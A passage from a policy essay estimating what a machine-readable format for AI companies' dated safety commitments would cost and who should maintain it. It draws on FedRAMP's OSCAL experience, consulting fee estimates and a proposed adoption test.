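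Building software for the companies that file would cost much more. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) says that providing such tools would take several years and a budget three to five times the programme's current one, or more. FedRAMP left the work to industry and to nonprofits such as the OSCAL Foundation. But it has to serve more than 500 cloud services with traditional certifications, while only about a dozen AI companies publish safety frameworks, and those companies could fill in records with a simple web form.

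Cloud security gives a high upper estimate of the companies' conversion costs. *OSCAL vs Traditional FedRAMP Documentation*, by the consultancy Elevate Consult, says that converting a security plan to OSCAL by hand can cost six figures in consulting fees, while automated tools start at around $8,000 to $30,000 a year. A security plan covers hundreds of controls in detail, so a safety framework should be much cheaper to convert.

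Zhu's study of framework changes traced about 60 commitments per pair of versions. If a company had that many commitments and spent an hour on each record, the first set would take about 60 hours. That would cost about $9,000 at $150 an hour, although legal review could easily multiply the figure.

The maintainer's costs are harder to estimate. Two or three full-time staff could probably write the schema, run a public archive and correct errors for $400,000 to $800,000 a year. This is a rough guess, but Performance.gov, which served far more organisations, received $795,000 a year in agency fees.

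AI companies could maintain the format themselves, but they might leave out fields they found inconvenient, such as the reviewer or earlier target dates. NIST has relevant experience from OSCAL, and an independent nonprofit could probably respond faster to changes in AI. Whichever organisation maintains the format, a separate one should check the companies' records, as GAO checks OMB's work.

FedRAMP's early 2026 proposal would have approved a public format if at least five certified companies agreed to use and maintain it, and removed any format that no company adopted within a year. This is a useful test for any new format, and an AI safety format could start the same way, with a few companies and only their dated commitments. That would also avoid the problem with OSCAL, which is too complex for most users.

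FedRAMP now uses a penalty as well as persuasion. According to Crowell, cloud services that don't follow its new rules by 1 February 2028 will lose their certification, and with it an important route to selling to federal agencies. A voluntary AI safety format would have no comparable penalty.
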